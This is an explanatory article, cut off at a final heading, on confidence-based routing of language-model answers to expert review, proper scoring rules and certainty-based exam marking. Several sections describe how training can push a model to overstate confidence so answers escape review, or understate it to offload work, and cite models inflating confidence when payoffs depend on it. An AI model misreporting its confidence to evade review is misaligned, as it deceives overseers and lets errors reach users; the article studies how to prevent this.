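# Honest confidence reports when low confidence sends an answer to expert review

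## How a stated confidence decides what gets reviewed

Confidence-based review is used where a language model's mistakes matter. The model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write text, answers a question and states how likely its answer is to be right. A human expert checks and corrects the answer if the stated likelihood is low; otherwise, it goes out unchecked. Because the stated likelihood also decides whether an answer is reviewed, it can drift for reasons that have little to do with the answer's quality once the outcome is used to train the model. The problem is to find reward schemes that keep these confidence reports honest.

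Sending low-confidence answers to human reviewers is an older idea than today's language models. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) describes an automated essay marker, the Intelligent Essay Assessor, that estimates how accurately it can score a response and sends the doubtful ones to people. The paper also cites earlier work on short-answer marking, which found that sending low-confidence scores to human raters can remove serious errors entirely on about half the test data.

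### From question to training signal

The policy, meaning the model in training, drafts an answer to a question and states a confidence r between 0 and 1. The system compares r with a review threshold t. If r is at or above t, the draft becomes the final answer without review. If r is below t, the draft goes to an expert, who checks it and replaces it if it is wrong. This hand-over is called deferral. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, studies such a rule for models small enough to run on a laptop. The model writes an answer letter and a whole-number confidence score, and a threshold determines whether it answers or defers to a human.

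Developers can use the result as a reward or as training data. To use it as a reward, a grader scores the final answer, or scores the draft against the expert's version, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. To use it as training data, developers train the model to imitate the expert's corrections. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses corrections as data for preference judgements, where a label records which of two responses people like better. A language model labels the whole dataset, people correct the labels that look most likely to be wrong, and the corrected set trains the next model. However, if a training set for imitation also contains unreviewed answers with their stated confidence, the policy learns to repeat high confidence on answers that nobody checked.

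### Why only the doubtful answers go to the expert

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) represent expert review as a queue with limited room. Each review has a cost, as does each question waiting in the queue and each wrong answer that gets out. The best rule is to defer a question to the expert when the model's chance of being right is below 1 − M/c, where c is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the full cost of one more review, including the delay it causes for later cases. This threshold changes with the backlog, and no questions are deferred when the queue is full.

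Choosing the right cases for expert review can save a good deal of work. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses a language model's confidence to choose which texts people should label, and needs over 25% fewer human labels in each of three social science tasks. Xu and colleagues match full human annotation with 6–7% of the effort, but they use a separate reward model to pick the cases. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, divide a shared budget of human labels among tasks according to how hard each proves to be, and report savings of up to 22.7% over an even split. The last two results support targeting in general, but leave open whether a model's own stated confidence is a good way to choose cases.

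A stated confidence has the advantage of needing little computation. Shen points out that it takes only one pass through the model and a text interface. A common alternative, measuring agreement among several sampled answers, requires generating the answer several times.

Low confidence is only a proxy for how much the expert can improve an answer. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) define the value of support as the probability that help would materially improve the output, and prove that the best policy is to ask for help when this value is high enough. If neither the model nor the expert can answer a question, confidence is low, but so is the value of support. If the expert is equally good on every question, choosing answers for review by low confidence selects the same ones as choosing them by value of support.

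### A running example

Set the threshold at 0.8. The expert's final answer is right 95% of the time, whatever the draft looked like. The policy's answers differ in their true chance of being right, written p, which runs from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 0.95. The value p is relative to what the model has to go on, so it can differ from the chance that a better-informed observer would give. If the policy reports p honestly, this happens:

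| True chance p | Stated confidence r | Route | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | expert | 0.95 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | expert | 0.95 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | stands | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | stands | 0.95 |

Review raises the coin toss's chance of being correct by 45 percentage points, but it would add nothing to the answer at 0.95. The answer at 0.85 ends up the least reliable of the four because it skips review but is less reliable than the expert. This is consistent with the cost rule of Saketos and colleagues, who assume that experts make no errors. If the expert errs 5% of the time, the rule sets the threshold at 0.95 − M/c, where M is the cost of a review and c is the cost of a wrong answer. The threshold is then 0.8 when a review costs 15% as much as a wrong answer. At 0.85, an expert would add only ten percentage points, which is too little to justify the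 cost of the review.

### What an incentive is for a trained model

A reward scheme is incentive compatible if reporting the true chance earns the highest expected reward. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study groups of models that compete for a coordinator's attention. They also require that no other report earn as much in expectation. Proper scoring rules, a family of scores for stated probabilities, meet this stricter requirement as long as the score is the only reward.

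The vocabulary comes from economics, where the one reporting is usually a person or a firm with something to gain. For a trained model the word "incentive" can mean something much thinner. Suppose that on some kind of question the policy has a handful of confidence values to choose from, and produces value i with probability πᵢ. Let uᵢ be the average reward that follows value i, and J the average reward over all values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show that each step of training pushes the weight on value i in proportion to

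πᵢ (uᵢ − J).

Reports become more common if their reward was above average and rarer if it was below. The derivation uses a calibration reward, but the algebra is the same for any reward that depends on the report.

Suppose a policy's answers each have a 0.7 chance of being correct, and it reports 0.7 confidence on 60% of tries and 0.9 on the other 40%. Suppose also that reports of 0.7 get an average reward of 0.5 and reports of 0.9 get 0.6, because unreviewed answers happen to get higher rewards. The overall average is 0.54. Training pushes each report up or down by its frequency times the difference between its reward and that average, which is 0.4 × 0.06 = +0.024 for 0.9 and 0.6 × (−0.04) = −0.024 for 0.7. After enough rounds, nearly every report is 0.9. This doesn't require a belief about reviewers, a plan to evade them, or deliberate lying.

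Because of the factor πᵢ, training barely pushes the policy towards a confidence value it almost never produces, even if that value would earn a high reward. When Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three open models before training, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. So the reward scheme determines which report training favours, and the values the model tends to report at the start affect how fast training reaches it, if it reaches it at all. If the reports don't change during a short training run, that is weak evidence that the incentives are sound.

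### Three faults that look alike

Stated confidence can go wrong with no review incentive anywhere in sight, and the repair depends on the cause.

The simplest case is a model whose stated confidence gives no usable indication of whether its answer is right. Shen tested eleven small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets. Larger models looked better calibrated only because their accuracy rose towards their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was right on 22.4% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.477, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

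A model whose stated confidence is uninformative may still have a better internal signal, which Shen did not test for. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did test for one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. The probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to the answer options separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, better than its stated confidence did. When the researchers strengthened or weakened an internal confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B, the share of questions that the model declined to answer varied between 7.0% and 66.5%. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also found a gap between stated confidence and answer probabilities in small models. On a hard ten-choice test, their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probabilities they gave to their own answers.

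The stated number may not be one stable quantity. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. They also let the models choose between answering, for +1 if right and −2 if wrong, and passing, for 0. Answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, but the models still passed on 26.8% of the questions with a stated confidence of 90 or more.

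None of these experiments trained a model with a review threshold, so overconfidence alone is poor evidence that a model has learned to avoid review.

A different fault arises when the model has a usable estimate but would earn more reward by reporting a different number. Detecting it requires changing the payoff while holding everything else fixed. Zhou and colleagues froze each model's candidate answer, evidence and initial confidence, then prompted the same model to report its confidence again under various payoff rules. When the report decided which candidates were selected, stated confidence was 0.218 higher than when the question was repeated neutrally. Since the answers and evidence were unchanged, a lack of knowledge can't explain the rise. The models read about the payoffs in the prompt and were not trained, so the result shows that a model's report can differ from its estimate but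 does not measure the effect of training.

The remaining fault is easy to miss because a model that has it can still score perfectly on the usual test. A model is calibrated on average if, among answers with the same stated confidence, the fraction that are right equals that confidence. It is calibrated per answer if r equals p for each answer, and a review threshold relies on this second property. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard example of a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated on average, but its stated confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

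In the running example, if 20 of 100 answers have a true chance of 0.5 of being correct and the other 80 have a true chance of 0.95, mean accuracy is 0.86. A policy that reports 0.86 every time is perfectly calibrated on average. But 0.86 is above the review threshold, so the expert reviews none of the answers, and about 14 wrong ones go out. With honest reports, the expert would have reviewed the 20 uncertain answers, and about 5 errors would have remained. If the split is 50 and 50 instead, mean accuracy falls to 0.725, which is below the threshold, so a policy that always reports the mean sends all 100 answers to the expert. About 5 errors remain, the same as with honest reports, but the expert spends twice as much time.

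Real models come close to this. In Shen's tests, Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of grade-school science questions correctly with an average calibration gap of only 0.068, yet its AUROC was 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. A standard correction applied afterwards cut the gap for the much weaker Gemma3-1B from 0.687 to 0.030 on the same questions, but Shen proves that any strictly increasing relabelling keeps the answers in the same order, so a threshold can pick out exactly the same sets of answers as before. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers had about twice the calibration error of stated confidence (0.070 against 0.037) but also about twice the power to sort right answers from wrong ones.

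Training can have the same result. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers minus a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The calibration error fell but the AUROC did not improve, because the model mostly shifted its reported confidence among a few values it used often. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, while its mean confidence dropped by 9.7%.

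Because p depends on the information available to the model, a constant report is honest when the model cannot distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. It becomes a fault when the model has a signal that would separate them and the report omits it. The results of Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this is often the case, at least in larger models.

### Overstating and understating

A review threshold gives the policy a reason to misreport its confidence that none of the untrained models above had. The direction of the misreporting depends on the stake in review, D, which is the expected reward the policy gains when an answer escapes review. If D is positive, training favours overstating confidence to avoid the expert. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a close parallel, in which a model reports how much each factor mattered in a hiring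 decision and auditors spend effort in proportion to the importance claimed. The model can avoid this scrutiny entirely by reporting zero for every factor. If D is negative, as it can be when the policy gets credit for the expert's corrected answer, training favours understating confidence, which leaves the hard work to the expert.

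## Scores that make the true probability the best report

We set the review threshold aside for now. The policy reports a confidence r, a grader checks whether the answer was right, and the policy receives a penalty that depends only on r and the grade. Reporting the true probability p gives the lowest expected penalty under some penalties of this kind, but not under others, including a very natural one.

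Weather forecasters met the problem first. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy, better known for the programming language Lisp, stated the general condition in 1956. Write y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, and let S(r, y) be the penalty. If the true chance is p, the expected penalty for reporting r is

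p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

The score is proper if, for every p, no report has a lower expected penalty than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Some authors treat scores as rewards to maximise, which only flips the sign.

### The Brier score, and a penalty that fails

The Brier score is the squared gap, (r − y)². Its expected value is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

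The second term does not contain r, so the policy can't change it by reporting differently. The first term is zero at r = p and positive everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

A penalty equal to the absolute gap between r and the outcome favors reports of 0 or 1. Its expected value is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r. This is linear in r, so its minimum is at r = 1 if p is above one half and at r = 0 if p is below one half. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the same example as a payment. A meteorologist who earns her stated chance of rain if it rains, and one minus that number if it doesn't, should always say 0% or 100%.

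For an answer with a true chance of 0.6, the expected penalties are as follows. The last column is the logarithmic score, defined below.

| Stated confidence r | Brier score | Absolute gap | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | infinite |

If the score is the absolute gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the best report is 1 for every answer that is more likely right than wrong, so a review threshold of 0.8 sends none of those answers to an expert.

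A reward that doesn't mention confidence can have the same fault. Some models pick from a fixed list of options, and the probability of picking an option doubles as the confidence in it. *SanSi* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a right pick and 0 for a wrong one is largest on average when all the probability is on one option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects a model trained this way to be overconfident. To fix this, *SanSi* subtracts the probability of the chosen option from the reward. Suppose option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%, and the model picks A with probability 0.8. Picking A earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average and picking B earns 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, so training moves probability towards B until the two averages are equal, when A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. In expectation, these steps follow the slope of the Brier score. *SanSi* reports lower calibration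 error than ordinary supervised training in each of three training runs (0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079), at about the same accuracy.

A language model that writes out its confidence needs one more step, because it can only choose among the numbers it is able to write. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the model's probability for each whole percentage from 0 to 100 by the Brier penalty for that percentage, then adds up the results. It proves that the expected penalty is lowest when all the probability is on the percentage nearest to the true chance. Consider again the policy that reported 0.7 on 60% of tries and 0.9 on the rest, when the true chance was 0.7. If the reward is minus the Brier score, the two reports receive −0.21 and −0.25 on average. Each training step then makes a report of 0.7 more likely and a report of 0.9 less likely, the reverse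 of what happened when unreviewed answers received more reward.

### How hard the logarithmic score hits a confident error

The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −log r for a right answer and −log(1 − r) for a wrong one. Setting the slope of the expected penalty to zero gives p/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), which holds only at r = p, so this score is also strictly proper.

The two scores differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer stated with 0.9 confidence receives a penalty of 0.81 under the Brier score and 2.30 under the logarithmic score. At 0.999, the penalties are 0.998 and 6.91. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches 1 and is infinite at 1.

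This happens with real forecasts. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compare four sources of solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better mean Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193), but their mean logarithmic score was infinite, while Dublin's was 0.587. The paper also quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected the logarithmic score because it makes a mistaken probability of zero "an unforgivable sin". His objection matters in practice for language models, which report confidences of 90% and above most of the time. A trainer who wants to use the logarithmic score has to keep reports away from 0 and 1, because a single error at 100% would outweigh everything else in the batch.

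### Why every proper score comes from a convex function

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a rigorous version of a result by the statistician Leonard Savage, which covers all proper scores at once. It is simplest with scores as rewards. Take any convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that bends upwards, and write G′(r) for its slope at r. Pay

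G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) for a right answer, and G(r) − rG′(r) for a wrong one.

The expected reward for reporting r when the true chance is p is G(r) + (p − r)G′(r), which is the height at p of the tangent to the curve G at r. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so the highest possible expected reward is G(p), which the policy gets by reporting p. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report gives a lower expected reward.

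For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). At r = 0.8 the curve has height −0.16 and slope 0.6, so the tangent's height at p = 0.6 is −0.16 − 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.28, which matches the table.

Conversely, if a score always makes honesty optimal, the expected reward for honest reports must be convex in p. Each report fixes two rewards, one for each outcome, so its expected reward is a straight line in p. Honest reporting must achieve the highest of these lines at every p, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, show that the same reasoning underlies mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people with private information. For example, a buyer's best attainable surplus in a truthful sales mechanism is convex for the same reason.

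The curve also determines how much a misreport reduces the expected score, which is the gap between the curve and the tangent. For the Brier score the gap is (r − p)², so a given misstatement loses the same amount anywhere on the scale. The logarithmic score's curve bends much more sharply near its ends, so overstating by 0.09 loses about 0.016 when the true chance is 0.5 and about 0.145 when it is 0.9.

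### A proper score as a bundle of bets

In 1989 Mark Schervish described the same family in a way that fits review better. For a given threshold θ, he considered a bet that accepts the answer if the stated confidence is above θ and declines it otherwise. The penalty is 2θ for accepting a wrong answer, 2(1 − θ) for declining a right one, and zero in the other two cases. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is 2θ(1 − p) for accepting and 2(1 − θ)p for declining, so accepting has the lower expected penalty exactly when p is above θ.

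*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) gives the example of a city that cancels its fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. The city only needs to know whether the chance is above 60%. A single bet is therefore proper but not strictly proper. If θ = 0.8 and the true chance is 0.6, the answer is declined whether the report is 0.6, 0.3 or 0, so all three reports receive the same score.

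Schervish showed that, under some technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted sum of these bets over all thresholds. With equal weights, the sum is the Brier score. For a wrong answer, the bets with θ below r lose, and integrating 2θ from 0 to r gives r². For a right answer, integrating 2(1 − θ) from r to 1 gives (1 − r)². The logarithmic score weights each threshold in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so thresholds near 0 and 1 get the most weight. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked this numerically in a betting game, where the weighted sum and the direct calculation both gave a gap of 0.0891 bits per round between one forecasting rule and the best possible forecast.

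The extra loss from a misreport comes from the bets it changes. Reporting 0.8 when the true probability is 0.6 changes only the bets with thresholds θ between those two numbers. Each of these bets loses 2(θ − 0.6) on average, and together they lose 0.04, the difference between 0.28 and 0.24 in the table.

The simple list of bets works only for outcomes with two values. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) explains that nothing as simple exists for three or more categories. The list does apply to answers that are either right or wrong, and to the certainty-based marking schemes that some exams use. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a score for training language models in the same way. It starts with a reward for answering or abstaining at one risk threshold and averages it evenly over all thresholds, which gives a Brier-type score.

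A review threshold t adds one more bet, which is accepted when the answer stands and declined when the answer goes to the expert. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) states the condition behind Schervish's result, that each threshold has to be the right one for its costs. Here, that means the policy must earn the same either way when its chance of being right is exactly t. Review then adds another proper score to the sum, and honest reports stay optimal because sums of proper scores are proper, as Gneiting and Raftery note.

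Now suppose that the threshold is 0.8 but the policy's payoffs are those of a bet at 0.6. For an answer with a true chance of 0.7, the policy's expected loss is 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36 if the answer stands and 2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.56 if it is reviewed. The policy therefore gains 0.20 by reporting at least 0.8 so that the answer stands, while the expected Brier penalty for overstating 0.7 as 0.8 is only 0.01. A strictly proper score gives the true probability the best expected score, but the penalty for a small misreport shrinks with the square of the error, so a misreport just large enough to cross a nearby threshold is penalized very little.

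### What the guarantee takes for granted

The proofs rest on four premises, and a review pipeline can break each of them.

The grader needs the outcome of every answer, whatever confidence the policy reported, but in a review pipeline the expert checks only the answers below the threshold. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a milder gap, in which sending a message to one department shows whether that department was the right one but not which other would have been. The trainer there still sees the result of the model's choice, whereas a review pipeline lacks that result when the model reports high confidence. If unchecked answers go unscored, any report of 0.8 or more receives no penalty, while an honest report of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25 on average.

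The report must also affect nothing except the score. Using it to route answers to review can distort it, even when the forecaster has nothing obvious to gain. At Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, one team issues thunderstorm outlooks in categories, with "likely" starting at about 30%, and forecasters then adjust the published probabilities to match. Loveday and colleagues found that the forecasters regularly lowered probabilities to just under 30%. For users with decision thresholds between 22% and 29%, the adjusted forecasts did worse than the automated forecasts they were based on. If a policy's reward depends on whether its answers are reviewed, it has a direct incentive to move its reports across the review threshold in the same way.

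The reporter also has to maximise its expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel assume a rational forecaster who does so, but a trained policy approaches the maximum in small steps and may never reach it. After Li and colleagues trained three models on the same question set, calibration error on held-out questions from that set fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for a Llama model, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for a Qwen model, although the score was proper for both. Review makes it harder to train a policy to the maximum when low confidence values are rare to begin with and when expert labels are too scarce for a long training run.

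Finally, the report must not change the outcome it is scored against, but a low report triggers a review meant to correct the answer. Suppose the pipeline scores r against the final answer, which is right 95% of the time after review. If the policy honestly reports 0.85 for an answer with that chance of being right, the answer goes out without review and the expected Brier penalty is 0.13. If it reports 0.79 instead, an expert reviews the answer and the expected penalty drops to 0.07. Scoring the draft rather than the final answer removes this particular incentive.

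The Brier score can still reward bad answers when the policy writes the answer as well as the confidence. The proof treats p(1 − p) as fixed, where p is the probability that the answer is right, but the policy can make that term zero by writing an answer that is certain to be wrong. A policy trained only to minimise its Brier score could write nonsense, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score, which is why schemes such as the one in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) add a reward for right answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed combinations of the two rewards lowered accuracy compared with training for accuracy alone, mostly on the harder questions.

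## Certainty-based marking in exams

Examiners also want both right answers and honest confidence, and some medical schools have used a proper score to get both since the 1990s. Under certainty-based marking, a student answers a question and states how sure she is of the answer. At University College London (UCL), she picks level 1, 2 or 3. A right answer scores 1, 2 or 3 marks at those levels, and a wrong one scores 0, −2 or −6.

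### Where the best level changes

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected marks are

- level 1: p
- level 2: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2
- level 3: 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6.

Levels 1 and 2 have the same expected mark when p = 4p − 2, which gives p = 2/3. Levels 2 and 3 have the same expected mark when 4p − 2 = 9p − 6, which gives p = 0.8. A student who wants the highest expected total should therefore choose level 1 below 2/3, level 2 between 2/3 and 0.8, and level 3 above 0.8. For the four answers in the running example, the expected marks are:

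| True chance p | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.40 | 1.65 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.80 | 2.55 | 3 |

Each step up the scale is one of Schervish's bets. Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains one mark if the answer is right and loses two if it is wrong, so it breaks even when the chance of being right is 2/3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains one mark or loses four, so it breaks even at 0.8. The scheme is proper but not strictly proper, because a student with a 0.70 chance of being right and one with a 0.78 chance should both choose level 2. The best expected mark also rises with the chance of being right, so a student doesn't gain by giving an answer she knows is wrong, as a policy could under a Brier score alone.

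A similar mark table can fail to reward honest confidence reports. In *Confidence-Based Marking*, Gardner-Medwin discusses a scheme with penalties of 1, 2 and 3 marks instead of 0, 2 and 6. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected marks are 2p − 1, 4p − 2 and 6p − 3. These are all multiples of 2p − 1, so level 3 is best for any answer more likely right than wrong, and a blank is best for the rest. A student who sensibly chose level 1 when unsure would score less than an overconfident classmate with the same knowledge.

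### From probability theory to medical exams

The statistician Bruno de Finetti wrote about measuring partial knowledge of a test question in 1965. A year later, Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill described scoring systems that asked for probabilities, in which a student maximises her expected score only by stating her real degree of belief. Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist, introduced the simpler three-level scheme at UCL in 1994, and UCL adopted it for parts of its medical exams from 2001. Moodle, a widely used online teaching platform, documents the same mark table in *Using certainty-based marking*.

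The first data came from voluntary revision. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, analysed 107 anonymous sessions in which medical students worked through a bank of 376 true/false questions. They were right on 56% of their level 1 answers, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each figure lies in the range where that level is the best choice.

This shows calibration on average but not for each answer. Half of the level 3 answers could have had a 0.95 chance of being right and the other half a 0.71 chance, which belongs at level 2.

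Gardner-Medwin's *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (2006) covers 17 UCL medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. The students had practised the scheme beforehand. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently an exam's questions rank the same students, was 92.4% for certainty-based scores and 88.7% for the number of right answers. Gardner-Medwin also split each exam into odd-numbered and even-numbered questions. Certainty-based scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.859, compared with 0.814 for the number of right answers. In the bottom third of each class, where most pass-or-fail decisions fall, the correlations were 0.560 for certainty-based scores and 0.428 for the number of right answers.

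A stable habit such as boldness would also make students' scores more consistent, so higher reliability doesn't by itself show that they report honestly. A better test is to use scores on one half of an exam to predict the number of right answers on the other half. Certainty-based scores did this with a correlation of 0.829, compared with 0.814 for the number of right answers. The difference is small, but boldness alone is unlikely to produce it, so the certainty levels seem to add some information about students' knowledge beyond which answers were right.

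Gardner-Medwin (2013) later analysed 17 UCL medical exams in *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores*, looking for a way to combine certainty-based marks with the proportion of right answers. He took a student's average certainty-based mark, subtracted the average she would have earned by using one suitable certainty level throughout, and added a tenth of the difference to her proportion of right answers. For example, a student who is right on 80% of questions would average 1.2 marks with a uniform level, so an actual average of 1.5 earns her a bonus of 3 percentage points. The bonus raised the correlation between exam halves from 0.80 to 0.86, which he equates to adding 57% more questions. Students keep their incentive to choose levels honestly because the mark subtracted depends only on how many answers were right.

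Most students in the 17 exams had the right share of correct answers at each confidence level. When a student did not, Gardner-Medwin raised her score by moving her answers to the level that suited her accuracy, so that nobody could blame a fail on poor calibration. The increase exceeded 2% on 3.1% of papers because of overconfidence and on 18% because of underconfidence. However, a student who counts on this adjustment has less reason to choose her levels carefully. The reliability figures also include the adjustment.

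### Did the marks make the students honest?

None of these exams had a comparison group under a different mark table, so good calibration could just reflect how students use a three-point scale. One trial at UCL suggests that beginners bring their own idea of low, middle and high certainty. For questions with more than two options, Gardner-Medwin tried milder penalties of 0, 1 and 4, which move the switching points to 0.5 and 0.75. In more than 10,000 answers from fairly inexperienced users practising for an admissions test, the certainty levels they chose fitted the original switching points better than the new ones.

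Practice with feedback may close that gap. Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022), in *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, used the scheme in a voluntary revision exam in Ljubljana. 78% of students found it fair and 94% found it useful, but they would need more practice before using it in graded exams. A trained policy needs practice even more, since it learns about the payoffs only through the rewards it receives.

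### A continuous scale at Örebro

A three-level scale discards most of the detail in a student's confidence. In *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*, Karlsson and Lunander (2025) let students at Örebro University in Sweden state their confidence as any whole percentage no lower than the chance of guessing correctly. A right answer earns points equal to the stated confidence, so a right answer given at 80% confidence earns 0.8 points.

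The penalty follows from requiring honesty. Call the score for a wrong answer f(x). The expected score is px + (1 − p)f(x), and for this to peak at x = p, the slope of f must be −x/(1 − x). Integrating gives

f(x) = x + ln(1 − x) + C,

where C is set so that a student who admits to a blind guess expects zero. With four options, a wrong answer scores −0.86 at a stated confidence of 0.8 and −3.66 at 0.99. Like the logarithmic score, the formula gives an infinite penalty at 1, so Karlsson and Lunander replaced that value with −5. A student whose true chance is 0.8 expects 0.47 points if she says so, 0.43 if she says 0.9 and −0.20 if she says 1.

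In one trial of certainty-based marking, 126 students in a basic statistics course answered 20 questions after a 15-minute introduction. The median student's average confidence was within one percentage point of their accuracy, but individual gaps ranged from 28 percentage points of underconfidence to 49 of overconfidence. Poor calibration lowered the median student's score by about 1.1 points and the worst-affected student's by 41.7, on a test with a maximum score of 20.

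The students' reward, however, depended on how their marks ranked against their classmates'. The top fifth earned five bonus points towards the course exam, the next fifth four, and so on down to one. A student already in the bottom fifth had nothing further to lose from a confident error, so the reward was not a proper score, even though the marks were.

### Risk aversion and the pass mark

The same difficulty affects any exam with a pass mark. Suppose a student has one question left under the UCL scheme, needs two more marks to pass, and has an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right. Level 1 has the highest expected mark but can't earn her two marks, while level 2 or 3 passes her with probability 0.6, so she should overstate her confidence. A student who already has exactly enough marks should choose level 1 even if her answer has a 0.95 chance of being right, because it is the only level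 that can't take her below the pass mark. In a real exam of 250 questions, students don't know their running totals, which makes this calculation harder, but a weak student can still improve her chance of passing by taking risks.

Karlsson and Lunander leave the size of this effect open. There is better evidence that high stakes make students cautious. Gardner-Medwin compared voluntary coursework with end-of-year exams for 331 UCL students under the same mark table. Students were right more often at every confidence level in the exams, which he attributes to greater risk aversion. He found no significant difference between men and women in either setting. The exams also came after more study and practice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stakes.

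Wu, Vanerum and colleagues (2021), in *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items*, tried to measure risk attitudes directly. They followed 334 first-year physiotherapy students through six exams, used a statistical model to estimate each student's chance of success on each question, and compared that estimate with the certainty level the student chose. Students understated their certainty when success was likely and overstated it when success was unlikely. Wu and colleagues attribute the understatement to risk aversion and the overstatement to risk seeking. Their mark table was only approximately proper, because its designers rounded one penalty to a whole number and capped the top level's penalty at the maximum reward. With the top penalty reduced, a student with a 0.95 chance of success earned 18 marks on average at the top level and 17.75 at the level below, when the two should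 have been equal. That slightly favours overstating a high chance, so it can't explain why students understated it.

At Örebro the pattern looked reversed: students were overconfident when they stated high confidence and underconfident when they stated low confidence. Karlsson and Lunander suggest that the lack of a pass mark may explain the difference. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that imprecise judgement could produce both patterns without any change in attitude to risk. Suppose half of a student's answers have a 0.9 chance of being right and half have a 0.6 chance, and she mistakes each kind for the other a quarter of the time. On the answers with a 0.9 chance, her average stated confidence is 0.825, so she seems underconfident. Of the answers on which she states 0.9, 82.5% are right, so she seems overconfident. Wu and colleagues grouped answers by chance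 of success, as in the first calculation, while Karlsson and Lunander grouped them by stated confidence, as in the second.

Risk aversion is also less of a worry for a trained policy, because standard reinforcement learning raises the average reward regardless of its spread. But if the trainer rewards a batch of answers only when its total score reaches a pass mark, the policy has the same incentive as the student to gamble or play safe.

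### Paying crowd workers to skip

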